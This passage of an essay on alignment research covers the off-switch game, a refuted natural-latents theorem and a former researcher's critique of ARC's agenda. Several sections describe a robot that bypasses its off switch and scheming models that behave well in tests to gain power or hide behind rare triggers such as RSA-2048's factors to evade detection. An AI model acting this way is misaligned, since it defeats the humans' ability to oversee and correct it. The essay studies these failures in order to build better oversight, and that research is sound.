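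The hard-coded button provides another justification. Under the same sign error, the button raises the average from below zero to 0.9. Because the error harms some designs more than others, a designer can learn from it. A designer would learn much less from an objection in which someone has cut the wire to the button, because no off switch would survive that.

Carey accepted that some part of the system has to work. He wanted that part to be a small shutdown module whose code people could verify, rather than the robot's entire model of the world and of human values. He also wanted the rest of the robot to have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its goals are wrong. He thought such a system was quite feasible within CIRL, but he did not supply one, and his experiments with indifference show why it would be hard to build.

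Other assumptions matter less, because the theory's basic idea holds without them. The original analysis of human error assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and the human's mistakes follow a particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. In this general solution, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

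*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) challenges more central assumptions of the argument. An AI might not value learning, in which case the information in a veto gives it no reason to wait. Even if it does value learning, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

The latter can happen when a person's behaviour fits more than one goal. Suppose filling a kettle is the only sensible first step towards making tea, and one of two equally good first steps towards making soup. If a robot initially considers tea and soup equally likely, seeing a person fill the kettle can raise its confidence in tea only to two-thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general version of this limit and connects it with incorrigibility. Researchers are still working on the problem nine years after Carey's paper.

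Carey's result received modest attention. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long survey of research directions, covers it in one sentence, noting that incorrigibility can still arise if the designers do not specify the robot's uncertainty appropriately. The summary is accurate but makes this condition sound like an implementation detail. Carey considered the condition the main difficulty, because a robot would have to be unsure about everything that could matter, and nobody can compute with that many possibilities.

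### When the robot knows something the human does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a later paper, finds problems even when nobody has made a programming error. It keeps a rational human and a robot that shares her goals exactly, but drops the assumption that she knows everything the robot knows. Russell co-authored both this paper and the original.

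Their main example involves deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The robot knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
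| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks permission, the human has to decide without knowing which code it has. Agreeing would earn them an average of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Across all four cases they earn an average of 1.

The human and the robot do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits for her decision only when the code is modern. She still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best they can do, so a robot that perfectly shares her goals bypasses the off switch half the time.

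The obvious fix is for the robot to say which code it has. She could then allow exactly the two good combinations, the average would rise to 2, and the robot could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general if the robot can tell the human everything it has observed. Their example matters because that isn't always possible. People worry most about shutting down AIs that have more sensors and think faster than humans, and such an AI may know far more than it can pass on. Adding communication can even backfire if it is still partial. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the robot one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

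Giving the human more information can also make the robot defer less or lower the average payoff. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot always defers if the human can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole version number, she makes better decisions about one type of code, and the best plan is for the robot to run the other type without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the robot defers less. In some other cases, if the human draws no conclusions from being asked, giving her more information can lower the average payoff, so the robot could have a reason to keep her less informed.

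This may not be bad, since the robot bypasses the switch only when doing so improves the average outcome for the human. Garber and his co-authors acknowledge this, but they reply that a payoff formula may not capture everything a person cares about, so the highest-scoring plan may not be the one she would want. They leave open how often situations in which the robot would bypass the switch arise in practice.

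Carey's kind of error could make that harmful. Suppose legacy code on version 2.0 really destroys the computer, at a value of −100, but the robot's table still lists −1. The robot runs legacy code without asking, as before, and the average falls from 7/4 to −23. If the robot had asked, a human who knew the true value would have refused permission on either version, for an average of 0.

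## A natural latents theorem refuted by a numerical search

Carey questioned the assumptions of the off-switch theorem, but the theorem remained true. In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that a published theorem in another alignment agenda was false, which also invalidated a larger proof that depended on it. They had hoped to improve the theorem, but a numerical search found a counterexample.

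### Concepts that two minds must share

In the ELK report, the breaker often relied on a predictor whose concepts were hard to translate into human ones. John Wentworth and David Lorell want to know when such a translation must exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, answer in terms of latents, the hidden quantities that a model uses to explain what it observes. They call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

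- Mediation: once you know the latent, one observation tells you nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: you can read the latent off either observation alone.

The main example of a natural latent is temperature. Two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so you can measure it in either part. Once you know it, knowing the positions and speeds of the molecules in one part doesn't help you predict those in the other.

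Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural. Anything the two observations have in common must pass through Bob's latent, so if both observations reveal Alice's latent, Bob's must determine it too. Conversely, Bob could use either observation as his latent, so Alice's must be readable from each one alone.

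This would help someone trying to find human concepts inside an AI. But some pairs of observations have no natural latent, so the theorem does not guarantee that every concept people care about can be translated.

### Two definitions and a $500 bounty

The gas example is unusually clean. A commenter on one of Wentworth and Lorell's posts suggested a messier one, in which the temperature of a room affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether you get goose bumps. Suppose both happen over roughly the same range of temperatures. Once you have seen the mirror, checking for goose bumps gives you almost no further information about the temperature, but you still do not know the temperature exactly. The temperature is therefore a natural latent only in a looser sense, which Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic. The stricter, deterministic sense requires each observation to nearly fix the latent's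 value. Whether the room is in the goose-bump range would meet that requirement.

For observations X and Y and a latent Λ, the definitions are:

| | Stochastic | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | I(X; Y given Λ) is small | I(X; Y given Λ) is small |
| Redundancy | I(Λ; Y given X) and I(Λ; X given Y) are small | H(Λ given X) and H(Λ given Y) are small |

I is the information that two variables share, and H is the uncertainty that remains about one.

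A stochastic latent can carry useless noise, such as the result of an unrelated coin toss, and still meet the conditions. Partly for this reason, a March 2025 version of the paper also had to assume that Alice's and Bob's latents are related only through the observations. The deterministic definition removes the need for this assumption but covers fewer cases, unless every stochastic natural latent has a deterministic counterpart that is nearly as good.

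Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that it does. The obvious way to prove this is to round off the latent, but a biased coin shows the difficulty. Suppose X and Y are two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Either batch gives the bias to within about three percentage points, which leaves its later digits unknown. If the bias is rounded to "mostly heads", either batch is enough to determine it, but the batches remain correlated because 700 heads in one still predict about 700 in the other. A proof has to show that some compromise between these two problems always works.

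In April 2025, they offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with error of roughly ε. They said 2ε or 3ε would be fine. They set no fixed amount for a disproof, but a counterexample might earn a fraction of the bounty, depending on how much hope it left for any similar conjecture.

They closed the bounty themselves four months later with *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, in which ∃ means "there exists". The problem had held up their research for months, and they expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents". One reader called it the first sign of progress on the core ideas in a long while.

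### The theorem and the search

The first half of that proof relied on a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell had just published in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). To resample the temperature in the mirror example, you look only at the mirror and draw a temperature at random from those that fit it. The draw ignores your skin, so once you know the state of the mirror, your skin gives you no further information about the new temperature. One of the two redundancy conditions therefore holds exactly. According to the theorem, if both conditions originally held with an error of at most ε, the other would still hold with an error of at most 9ε.

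Gillen and Harwood had planned to try for the bounty as part of a project at Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, but Wentworth and Lorell published their proof just before the project began. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) say they decided to work through the proof instead and try to improve the factor of 9. They found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days verifying it. The Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government funder, paid for Harwood's part of the work, and they list no funder for Gillen's.

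They searched for numerical evidence of a smaller factor before trying to prove one, and their program returned a ratio above 10. One of them was "totally convinced" that this was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in the code. He and his colleague had already checked the proof and felt confident of every step. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, in their own searches and had dismissed them as numerical errors.

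A toy case, simpler than the one they found, also breaks the theorem and shows why the suspicion was reasonable. Two gauges monitor a machine, and m is a very small probability:

| First gauge | Second gauge | Fault? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | No | 1 − 2m |
| Odd | Normal | No | m |
| Odd | Odd | Yes | m |

The second gauge always shows whether there is a fault. The first gauge reads "odd" with probability 2m, and when it does, there is a 50% chance of a fault. The errors in the two redundancy conditions are therefore 0 and 2m × ln 2, or about 1.39m.

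Now resample the fault from the first gauge, by tossing a coin whenever it reads "odd". Someone who sees only a normal reading on the second gauge would put the chance of a resampled fault at about m/2. If the first gauge reads "odd", the chance is actually one half. The first gauge now adds a great deal of information, and the error in the second condition rises to about

m × (½ ln(1/m) + 0.15)

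This is about 5 times the original error when m is one in a million, well within the theorem's bound of 9 times, but about 10 times when m is one in a trillion. The ratio grows without limit as m shrinks further. The theorem applies only when every combination has some chance of occurring, but giving the missing combinations probabilities far smaller than m meets that condition and barely changes these figures.

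A violation that appears only at such tiny probabilities could be a rounding error, because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits and rounds 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰ to 1. Gillen and Harwood switched to sympy, a program that can calculate to any chosen precision, and the violation remained. Wentworth and Lorell extended the example to probabilities as small as about 10⁻⁹⁰, and the ratio kept growing. Gillen and Harwood later discovered that sympy had a bug that sometimes lost precision, and moved to another program.

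### The faulty step

The theorem measures error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is roughly the average cost of making predictions from a distribution Q when the truth is P:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P × ln(P/Q)

KL divergences are awkward to add together, because the divergence from A to C can be larger than the divergences from A to B and from B to C combined. The proof got around this in three steps:

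1. Replace the latent with one that is usually blank and shows the original value only with probability z. Every error shrinks by the same factor z, so it is enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
2. For tiny errors, replace each KL divergence with twice the squared distance between the square roots of the probabilities.
3. Add up the distances. The path from one end of the argument to the other has three stages of at most equal length, so the whole distance is at most three times as long, and its square is at most nine times as large.

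The second step is normally safe when two distributions are close. If P gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and Q gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the approximation is within 1% of the true divergence. But the approximation is only safe if the ratio Q/P is close to 1 for each outcome, and the first step doesn't change that ratio because it multiplies both probabilities by z.

Suppose a rare outcome has probability z under P and 4z under Q, and a common outcome takes up the rest. For small z:

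exact divergence = z ln(z/4z) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − 4z)) ≈ −1.39z + 3z = 1.61z

approximation = 2 × [(√z − √(4z))² + (√(1 − z) − √(1 − 4z))²] ≈ 2z

The approximation is about 24% too high, however small z becomes. When the discovery was announced, one of the theorem's authors first replied that the neglected terms still go to zero, so the flaw might not be fatal. But those terms shrink no faster than the divergence they are supposed to correct.

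A constant error of 24% would only have required a factor larger than 9, but there is no limit to how far the approximation can fall below the exact divergence, so no fixed factor could save the theorem. For example, if the rare outcome is a million times less likely under Q than under P, the exact divergence is about 12.8z, while the approximation is still only about 2z. A commenter had written that the scaling step felt "like magic" and made them suspicious, though they thought everything else made sense.

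### The first repairs

Wentworth and Lorell posted their reactions under the original theorem as they worked. They first checked whether the counterexample was real, and after running the code and reworking the mathematics they were more convinced that it was. A few updates later they were more than 80% sure that they had "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

The translation theorem was not part of that chunk. Wentworth and Lorell had rewritten *Natural Latents* for the deterministic definition in September, and the paper's stated assumptions do not include the resampling result. But they had lost the reason to think the narrower definition covered everything the broader one did.

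They next tried a more general conjecture about applying several of these conditions one after another. Lorell disproved its broadest version with his own numerical search. After discussing the problem with a language model, they proved the part they most needed, a lemma about forcing both redundancy conditions onto a distribution, one after the other. The total KL divergence from the original distribution is at most the sum of the divergences from forcing each condition separately. For the two gauges, the total is about 1.19m and the sum is 1.39m. The gauges do not violate this lemma because it measures the error from the original distribution, in which the surprising faults never occur, whereas the refuted theorem measured it from the resampled one. They said the language model's help slightly raised their estimate of how useful such models were to their work.

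A fuller repair followed about two weeks after the counterexample. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, replaced the KL divergence with one that compares each distribution to the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The square root of this quantity is a true distance, so the distances for the three stages can be added directly, without the scaling step or the approximation. The new theorem also covers mediation, which the old one did not. If the errors in all three conditions are at most ε, the errors after resampling are at most (2√ε + √ε)² = 9ε, the same factor as before.

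The repair works because the Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, however surprising an outcome is. It is less clear whether this divergence measures the right thing. A commenter argued that the KL divergence belongs in the theory because it measures how much a mind loses by predicting the world with a simplified model, and minds should prefer concepts that keep that loss low. Lorell replied that he and Wentworth weren't sure whether they could or should switch all their work to the new measure, and he did not defend the change on principle.

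Another commenter, hoping for "cheap cred" after the old theorem was refuted, had a language model write a program to search for counterexamples to the new one. The program found none, but the commenter had not read its code. Early versions raised every probability below one in ten billion to that level, so they could not represent the most extreme counterexamples to the old theorem. I would put no weight on this search, but the new proof is short enough to check by hand.

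### Trying to prove the conjecture

The new resampling theorem did not rescue the larger proof. But Gillen and Harwood had refuted only a step in that proof, so their result did not clearly qualify for even the fraction of the bounty offered for a counterexample. They thought the conjecture was true, and they went on to try to prove it.

Harwood pointed out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that two simple deterministic latents are always available: a copy of X or Y, which works well when X and Y are closely correlated, and a constant, which works well when they are nearly independent. The better of these has an error no larger than the smallest of I(X; Y), H(X given Y) and H(Y given X). If, for example, every stochastic latent had an error of at least half that bound, the conjecture would follow with a factor of 2.

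A commenter ruled this out with a counterexample. Let X and Y be strings of random bits whose first halves match and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, but all three quantities are as large as the shared half, so no fixed fraction of them can be a lower bound on the error.

The numerical evidence was more encouraging. When X and Y each had two possible values, the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times as bad as the best stochastic one. With three values each, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79, though the program often got stuck on poor solutions. In January 2026, Harwood and Gillen wrote that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in the next year or two.

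### A proof that its author has not fully read

Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell announced in *Redux* a proof written with language models in Lean, the proof-checking program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had used for their debate theorem. He had spent about a month finding ways to use the models. The theorem is that for any X and Y with finitely many values, and any latent, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the original. Lorell thanked Gillen and Harwood for finding the original flaw.

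Lorell did not write the proof out in prose, and said he had not gone over it very carefully. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture. Before Lorell's post appeared, someone else had written their own formal version of the conjecture without AI. With a little extra code, Lorell's proof established that version too. This is much better evidence of a match than a second reading by another language model would have been.

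Two commenters in the same discussion ran into this danger. One used GPT-5.6 to extend the result to any number of observations, then noticed that the theorem covered a weaker kind of natural latent than intended and had to extend it again. The other had spent weeks prompting Anthropic's Claude Fable for a proof of the original conjecture, and gave up after the model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times.

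Language models also helped with refutation. One commenter wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent had to satisfy mediation at least as well as the stochastic one. Another user posted a counterexample produced by Claude Opus 5. X is a fair coin toss, and Y is an unreliable copy of it. The stochastic latent reveals X 1% of the time and is otherwise blank, which makes X and Y slightly more independent with only a small redundancy error. A constant latent does not make them any more independent, so it fails the mediation requirement. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error at least 100 times as large as the stochastic one's. This ratio grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals X less often. The commenter agreed that this version was false and started looking for a weaker one.

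Contributors have since reported Lean proofs that lower C to 698 and then 96, and another proof that it must be at least 1.948. The conjecture is therefore true for some constant, but 96 is far above the bounty's target of 2 or 3. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 0.96 bits, nearly the uncertainty of a coin toss. Lorell wants a constant closer to 2 and a proof that people can follow.

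He and Wentworth had expected to build most of their later work on this result. The commenter who proposed the stronger theorem enjoyed the problem and had used a lot of computing power on it, but did not think it was particularly important to the wider research agenda.

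## A former researcher's case against ARC's agenda

Gillen and Harwood could settle their case with a few numbers because Wentworth and Lorell had stated a theorem, but David Matolcsi had no theorem to attack. He worked as a theorist at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, lost confidence in its research agenda, and left. His three-post series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) lists the problems he thought would stop the agenda. For most of them, he gives an example that the planned method would have to handle and reports that nobody at ARC knew how.

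He could hardly have done more, because a breaker needs a definite algorithm and ARC did not have one yet. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks and another building the road in New York by discussing how to use explanations that did not exist. Matolcsi also warned that he had never fully understood what Christiano and Mark Xu had in mind, and they had the most complete view of the plan. Where he says ARC had no solution to a problem, it may have had one he did not understand, though he was fairly sure it had no simple and clearly convincing one.

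### Explanations that nobody has to read

After the ELK prize, ARC stopped looking for a way to train an honest reporter directly. It began trying to explain mathematically why a network behaves as it does, so that a computer could use the explanation to catch bad behaviour.

The explanations ARC wanted are weaker than proofs. Suppose you want to estimate what share of whole numbers are divisible by both 4 and 6. One in 4 is divisible by 4 and one in 6 by 6, so if the two properties were unrelated, one in 24 would have both. The true figure is one in 12, because both kinds of number are even. Half of even numbers are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, which gives one in 6 even numbers, or one in 12 of all whole numbers. This estimate still assumes that the two properties are unrelated, but only among even numbers. ARC calls an argument like this a heuristic explanation.

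The plan, as Matolcsi described it, was roughly this:

1. While a company trains a model, a second process searches for a heuristic explanation of the model's behaviour, guided by a score for the explanation's quality.
2. One program uses the explanation to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic.
3. Another program compares each new output with the explanation and flags any output that the model produced for an unusual reason.

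The explanation would be far too long for people to read, so only programs would use it. ARC calls the second step low probability estimation. If a company can afford 10,000 test runs and sees no catastrophe, it can't tell whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. At the higher rate, a model that handles a million requests would cause about ten catastrophes.

The third step, mechanistic anomaly detection, was ARC's new approach to ELK. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the example of the diamond in the vault. In the training examples, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If they later show one because someone has tampered with them, that explanation no longer holds, and the program can raise an alarm even if no human could understand the tampering.

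All of this depends on ARC's no-coincidence principle, which holds that every surprising pattern has an explanation not much longer than a description of the pattern. Matolcsi found this dubious even in mathematics. The Hadamard conjecture concerns square grids of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect such a grid to exist for every size that is a multiple of four, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple reason why. The principle therefore more or less committed them to believing that the conjecture is false or that everyone has overlooked a simple explanation. The conjecture can't yet serve as a counterexample to the principle, because ARC hasn't formally defined what an explanation is or how simple one is.

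### Where an explanation should stop

Matolcsi's biggest worry was about the search for explanations. If you type "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model, it continues with "Obama". A full explanation would include the 2008 election and its causes, but these are not inside the network. An explanation found by the search therefore has to take as given that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training data.

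But once the search can accept brute facts, it could also accept that the model behaves well whenever it is tested. A deceptive model would show the same pattern. The search would need to break that fact down into something like "the model wants power" and "behaving well in tests helps it get power".

ARC planned to give the search a limited computing budget and use the score to direct it to the facts that mattered most, rather than draw a sharp line between the two cases. Matolcsi replied with the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two facts. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards, so the search might spend its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and run out before finding the deception. To prevent this, ARC would have to limit the search to what the model itself understands,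 and Matolcsi never learned how anyone would define that.

He noticed that colleagues often put off their hardest questions until someone had dealt with brute facts, and he came to think the project would most likely fail at that step.

### False alarms and missed triggers

The anomaly detector has to distinguish an unusual deception from an unusual success. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the vault's AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, so the diamond drops back into place. The cameras show the diamond because it is there, but the detector might raise a false alarm because the training examples contained no nanobots. Matolcsi thought that even a new type of drill might set off the detector, while his colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases. He wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, since no detector existed.

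The detector could also miss a betrayal. A scheming model behaves well in training because doing so will help it gain power later, and it betrays people for the same reason, so its reason for the betrayal is not unusual.

ARC's more specific idea for detecting tampering was to imagine deleting half of the AI's actions. If the AI was honestly guarding the diamond, the cameras might then show an empty vault, but they would agree with each other. If it was faking the pictures, one camera might show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. Matolcsi replied with a case in which a robber also attacks the cameras. An honest AI defends all of them, but if half of its actions are deleted, some cameras show the robber's fake picture and others do not, so the test wrongly flags the honest AI. ARC acknowledged this counterexample and had no answer to it. The counterexample defeats one proposed repair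 but does not rule out other ways of detecting tampering.

A different weakness of low probability estimation is that missing a correlation between properties of the input can make an estimate far too low. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each of these properties appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But if a prompt with one of them has a 10% chance of having each of the others, the chance is about 2 in a million, which is 250,000 times higher. The correlation depends on the people who write prompts, so studying the network may not reveal it. ARC's position was that an estimate only has to reflect the information contained in the model. Matolcsi thought this was reasonable but could not work out exactly what this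 position meant.

ARC could instead train the model to lower the estimated risk, without believing the number. But a scheming model might choose a trigger that no test is likely to contain. In an example that Matolcsi credits to Christiano, the model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be too hard to factor. Those factors have almost no chance of appearing in any set of test prompts that people can describe today, so the estimated risk is tiny and there is almost nothing for training to correct. When someone eventually factors the number, the model can check the answer and start misbehaving. ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated method for such cases.

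The early experiments did not help ARC's case either. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a study to which Matolcsi had contributed some theory, the method inspired by heuristic explanations beat plain sampling but not methods that search for inputs likely to produce the rare output.

Matolcsi put the chance that the full agenda would work at about 0%, though he admitted that this might sound overconfident. He said his colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. He still thought they might discover a useful technique along the way, and said nobody should think less of them for trying a more ambitious plan than other researchers who study the insides of networks.

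### ARC's reply

A researcher at ARC replied in the comments that, in their personal opinion, the best case for the work rested on an intermediate goal, which was to develop a formal framework for heuristic arguments well enough that ARC could convincingly apply it to neural networks. This case did not depend on the plan Matolcsi had criticised, or on discovering something useful by accident. The researcher thought the framework would probably be useful for something, just as a complete account of a network's inner workings would be. Estimating rare failures and detecting anomalies were test cases that ARC could revise. The researcher also agreed that false alarms, tiny estimates and brute facts were serious problems.

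Matolcsi then asked what anyone could do with the framework without solving the problem of brute facts. The researcher discussed this with others and replied that Matolcsi was "basically right", because any realistic model that might be dangerous will have learned from real data. They had found one exception, a case where both the catastrophe and the set of inputs could be defined formally, but did not find it especially compelling. The researcher still expected brute facts to be easier to handle once ARC knew what an explanation was, but agreed that ARC should work on both problems in parallel "to some extent".

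The intermediate goal is a fair answer to the objection that ARC's work is worthless unless the whole plan succeeds. It is a weaker answer to the problem of brute facts, which ARC would still have to solve before using the framework on the models it worries about.

### A critic who partly changed his mind

Another critic spent about three months at ARC on a work trial and left unconvinced. He thought its researchers defended a modest claim, that statistical guesses often work in mathematics, but pursued a much bolder one, that a single formal language could combine such guesses with proofs. He later withdrew part of this objection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson helped him see how the no-coincidence principle connects the two claims.

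His argument concerns circuits, which are fixed sequences of simple logical operations. A circuit with 20 input bits and 5 output bits has about a million possible inputs. The chance that a random function outputs 00000 for none of them is (31/32)^1,048,576, or about one in 10^14,458. But it is easy to build a circuit that never outputs 00000, for example by always setting the final output bit to 1. Someone who finds a circuit that never outputs 00000 should therefore expect to find a reason in how it is built.

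The reason might be statistical. If an output bit depends on only three input bits, there are eight possible cases, and a random rule gives 0 in all of them with probability 1/256. The reason might also be a mathematical fact. A circuit could check instances of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and always output 0 because the conjecture is true. A full list of reasons would have to include both kinds, so a language that combines statistics with proof no longer seemed arbitrary to him.

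He still expected any very general version of the principle to fail, partly because some true statements have no proof and partly because cryptography can hide a reason from anyone without the key. He had changed his mind about whether ARC had found a coherent and interesting mathematical question. Matolcsi's main doubts were about applying the answer to systems that learn from the real world, so both of them could be right.

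### The obstacles in 2026

ARC has since narrowed its immediate goal. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman reports the fastest progress he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. He attributes most of it to the more concrete aim of estimating a network's behavior more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that some method can always do at least as well as this kind of sampling, on average over random networks of a given design.

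The method must never assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Michael Winer illustrates this in his 2026 account on the Alignment Research Center's website, using the numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If you check 100 numbers and 60 score +1, sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. ARC's kind of estimator starts from a guess of zero and adds only the checked surplus of 20, which gives 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. It treats the surplus as luck unless someone supplies a reason for it. Similarly, it would not predict that a model will behave well elsewhere merely because the model had behaved well in tests.

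The main success so far concerns simple layered networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate a network's average output by calculating means, variances and more complicated statistics layer by layer. The researchers tested it on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invites people to improve on these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, notes that the methods break down as networks get deeper and calls the ultimate goal, trained networks, "remarkably hard". A random network has learned nothing, so this progress does not yet address the obstacles Matolcsi describes.

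ARC has a new answer to his biggest worry. In 2025, its researchers expected to accept some aspects of a network's own calculations as brute facts, such as a chess program's estimate that a queen is worth nine pawns. In 2026, someone who had recently returned to ARC commented on Matolcsi's first post that ARC now intends to explain everything a network computes and accept brute facts only about the data. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact about the data, but "the model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search that favors simple facts would not select it.

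The effort spent on the search would no longer have to be rationed, either. ARC hopes for one explanation, about as large as the model, that covers whatever the model has learned, with the estimator working out the remaining details by computing for longer. This would avoid the problem of rediscovering Newton's theory. The commenter admitted that it also makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to earlier steps. Winer is least confident about one of those steps, identifying what a network has learned and putting it in a form the estimator can use. He calls many of ARC's ideas about this "half-baked", says ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and writes that continued failure to find good ones would be "a huge red flag".

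Anomaly detection is still only a hope, and ARC now treats it as optional and has mostly set it aside. Nobody has answered the nanobot example, and ARC has lost its most direct way of telling a safe diamond from a faked picture. An estimator could predict whether people would find something terribly wrong if they investigated, but investigators would miss a good enough deception. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help trainers reward the real causes of what people observe, though he says ARC has not spent much time on this recently.

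Estimating the probability of rare catastrophes remains central to the plan, and the RSA-2048 example is still a problem for it. Winer proposes watching a model during training and giving the estimator each new fact the model learns. That could expose a scheme based on science that the model knows and people do not, but it would not give the estimator the prime factors of RSA-2048, which the model has not learned either.

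Winer now believes that robust checks require watching the training, which is also his answer to obfuscation, the scrambling that defeated some entries for the ELK prize. If nobody can read a scrambled model once it is finished, ARC has to record what the model learns during training. Matolcsi had asked what would happen if a company had already trained its base model and was only refining it. He thought ARC might have to ask the company to start again from scratch, which could be fatal to the plan. This was one of his smaller points, but it is more serious now that ARC has less room to settle for analysing the finished model.

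### Did the critique change the agenda?

ARC changed direction the same year Matolcsi published his posts, but this is weak evidence that he caused the change. He described obstacles that the team had already discussed while he was there. The researcher who replied to him said that ARC was already focused mainly on finding concrete points of disagreement and testing them. Winer attributes the change to the matching sampling principle and the technical progress that followed it, and says that much of what is now central to the agenda is missing from Matolcsi's posts.

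ARC took the posts seriously. It supported Matolcsi while he wrote them, and the Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends them to readers. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry on ARC's approach in a review of the field, lists them among the agenda's outputs. The 2026 comment responds to them passage by passage. But none of this shows that the posts changed which problems anyone at ARC works on.

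A dated research plan that named one of his obstacles and the decision it led to would be much better evidence. The closest thing is the promise to work on brute facts in parallel, which ARC seems to have done little to keep. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC had spent "very little time thinking concretely" about real data, although he also said that the problem had become a series of well-defined technical questions over the previous few months.

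Matolcsi also said what would change his mind. If ARC found one method that could explain several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list, he would be "extremely impressed and surprised". If the method worked for only one task, he would want to look at the details. ARC researchers said in 2026 that they could not yet explain even the simplest networks of this kind to their own standard. Christiano thinks there is a less than 50% chance that good explanations are practical to find. If the agenda fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

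## Telling a decisive counterexample from a nitpick

Matolcsi's objections may turn out to be fatal to ARC's agenda, or ARC may find affordable ways around them. A grant-maker who has to decide before then needs a way to judge an objection that does not depend on how alarming it sounds. Six questions cover most of what matters:

1. Does the objection refute the main claim, a step in the argument for it, or one way of implementing it?
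2. Do the proposal's stated assumptions allow the case?
3. Is the case likely enough to matter, given what the proposal claims?
4. What is the cheapest repair, and what does it cost?
5. Does the case defeat a whole family of proposals?
6. Can other people reproduce it?

### A broken proof and a false conclusion

An objection can ruin the argument for a claim that is nevertheless true. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, illustrates this with an imaginary class discussing Euler's formula for solids with flat faces:

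corners − edges + faces = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. To prove the formula, the teacher imagines a hollow rubber solid, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat. With one face gone, the total should be 1. Next the teacher draws diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Finally the teacher removes the triangles one by one, claiming that each removal also leaves the total unchanged. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, so its total is 1, as required.

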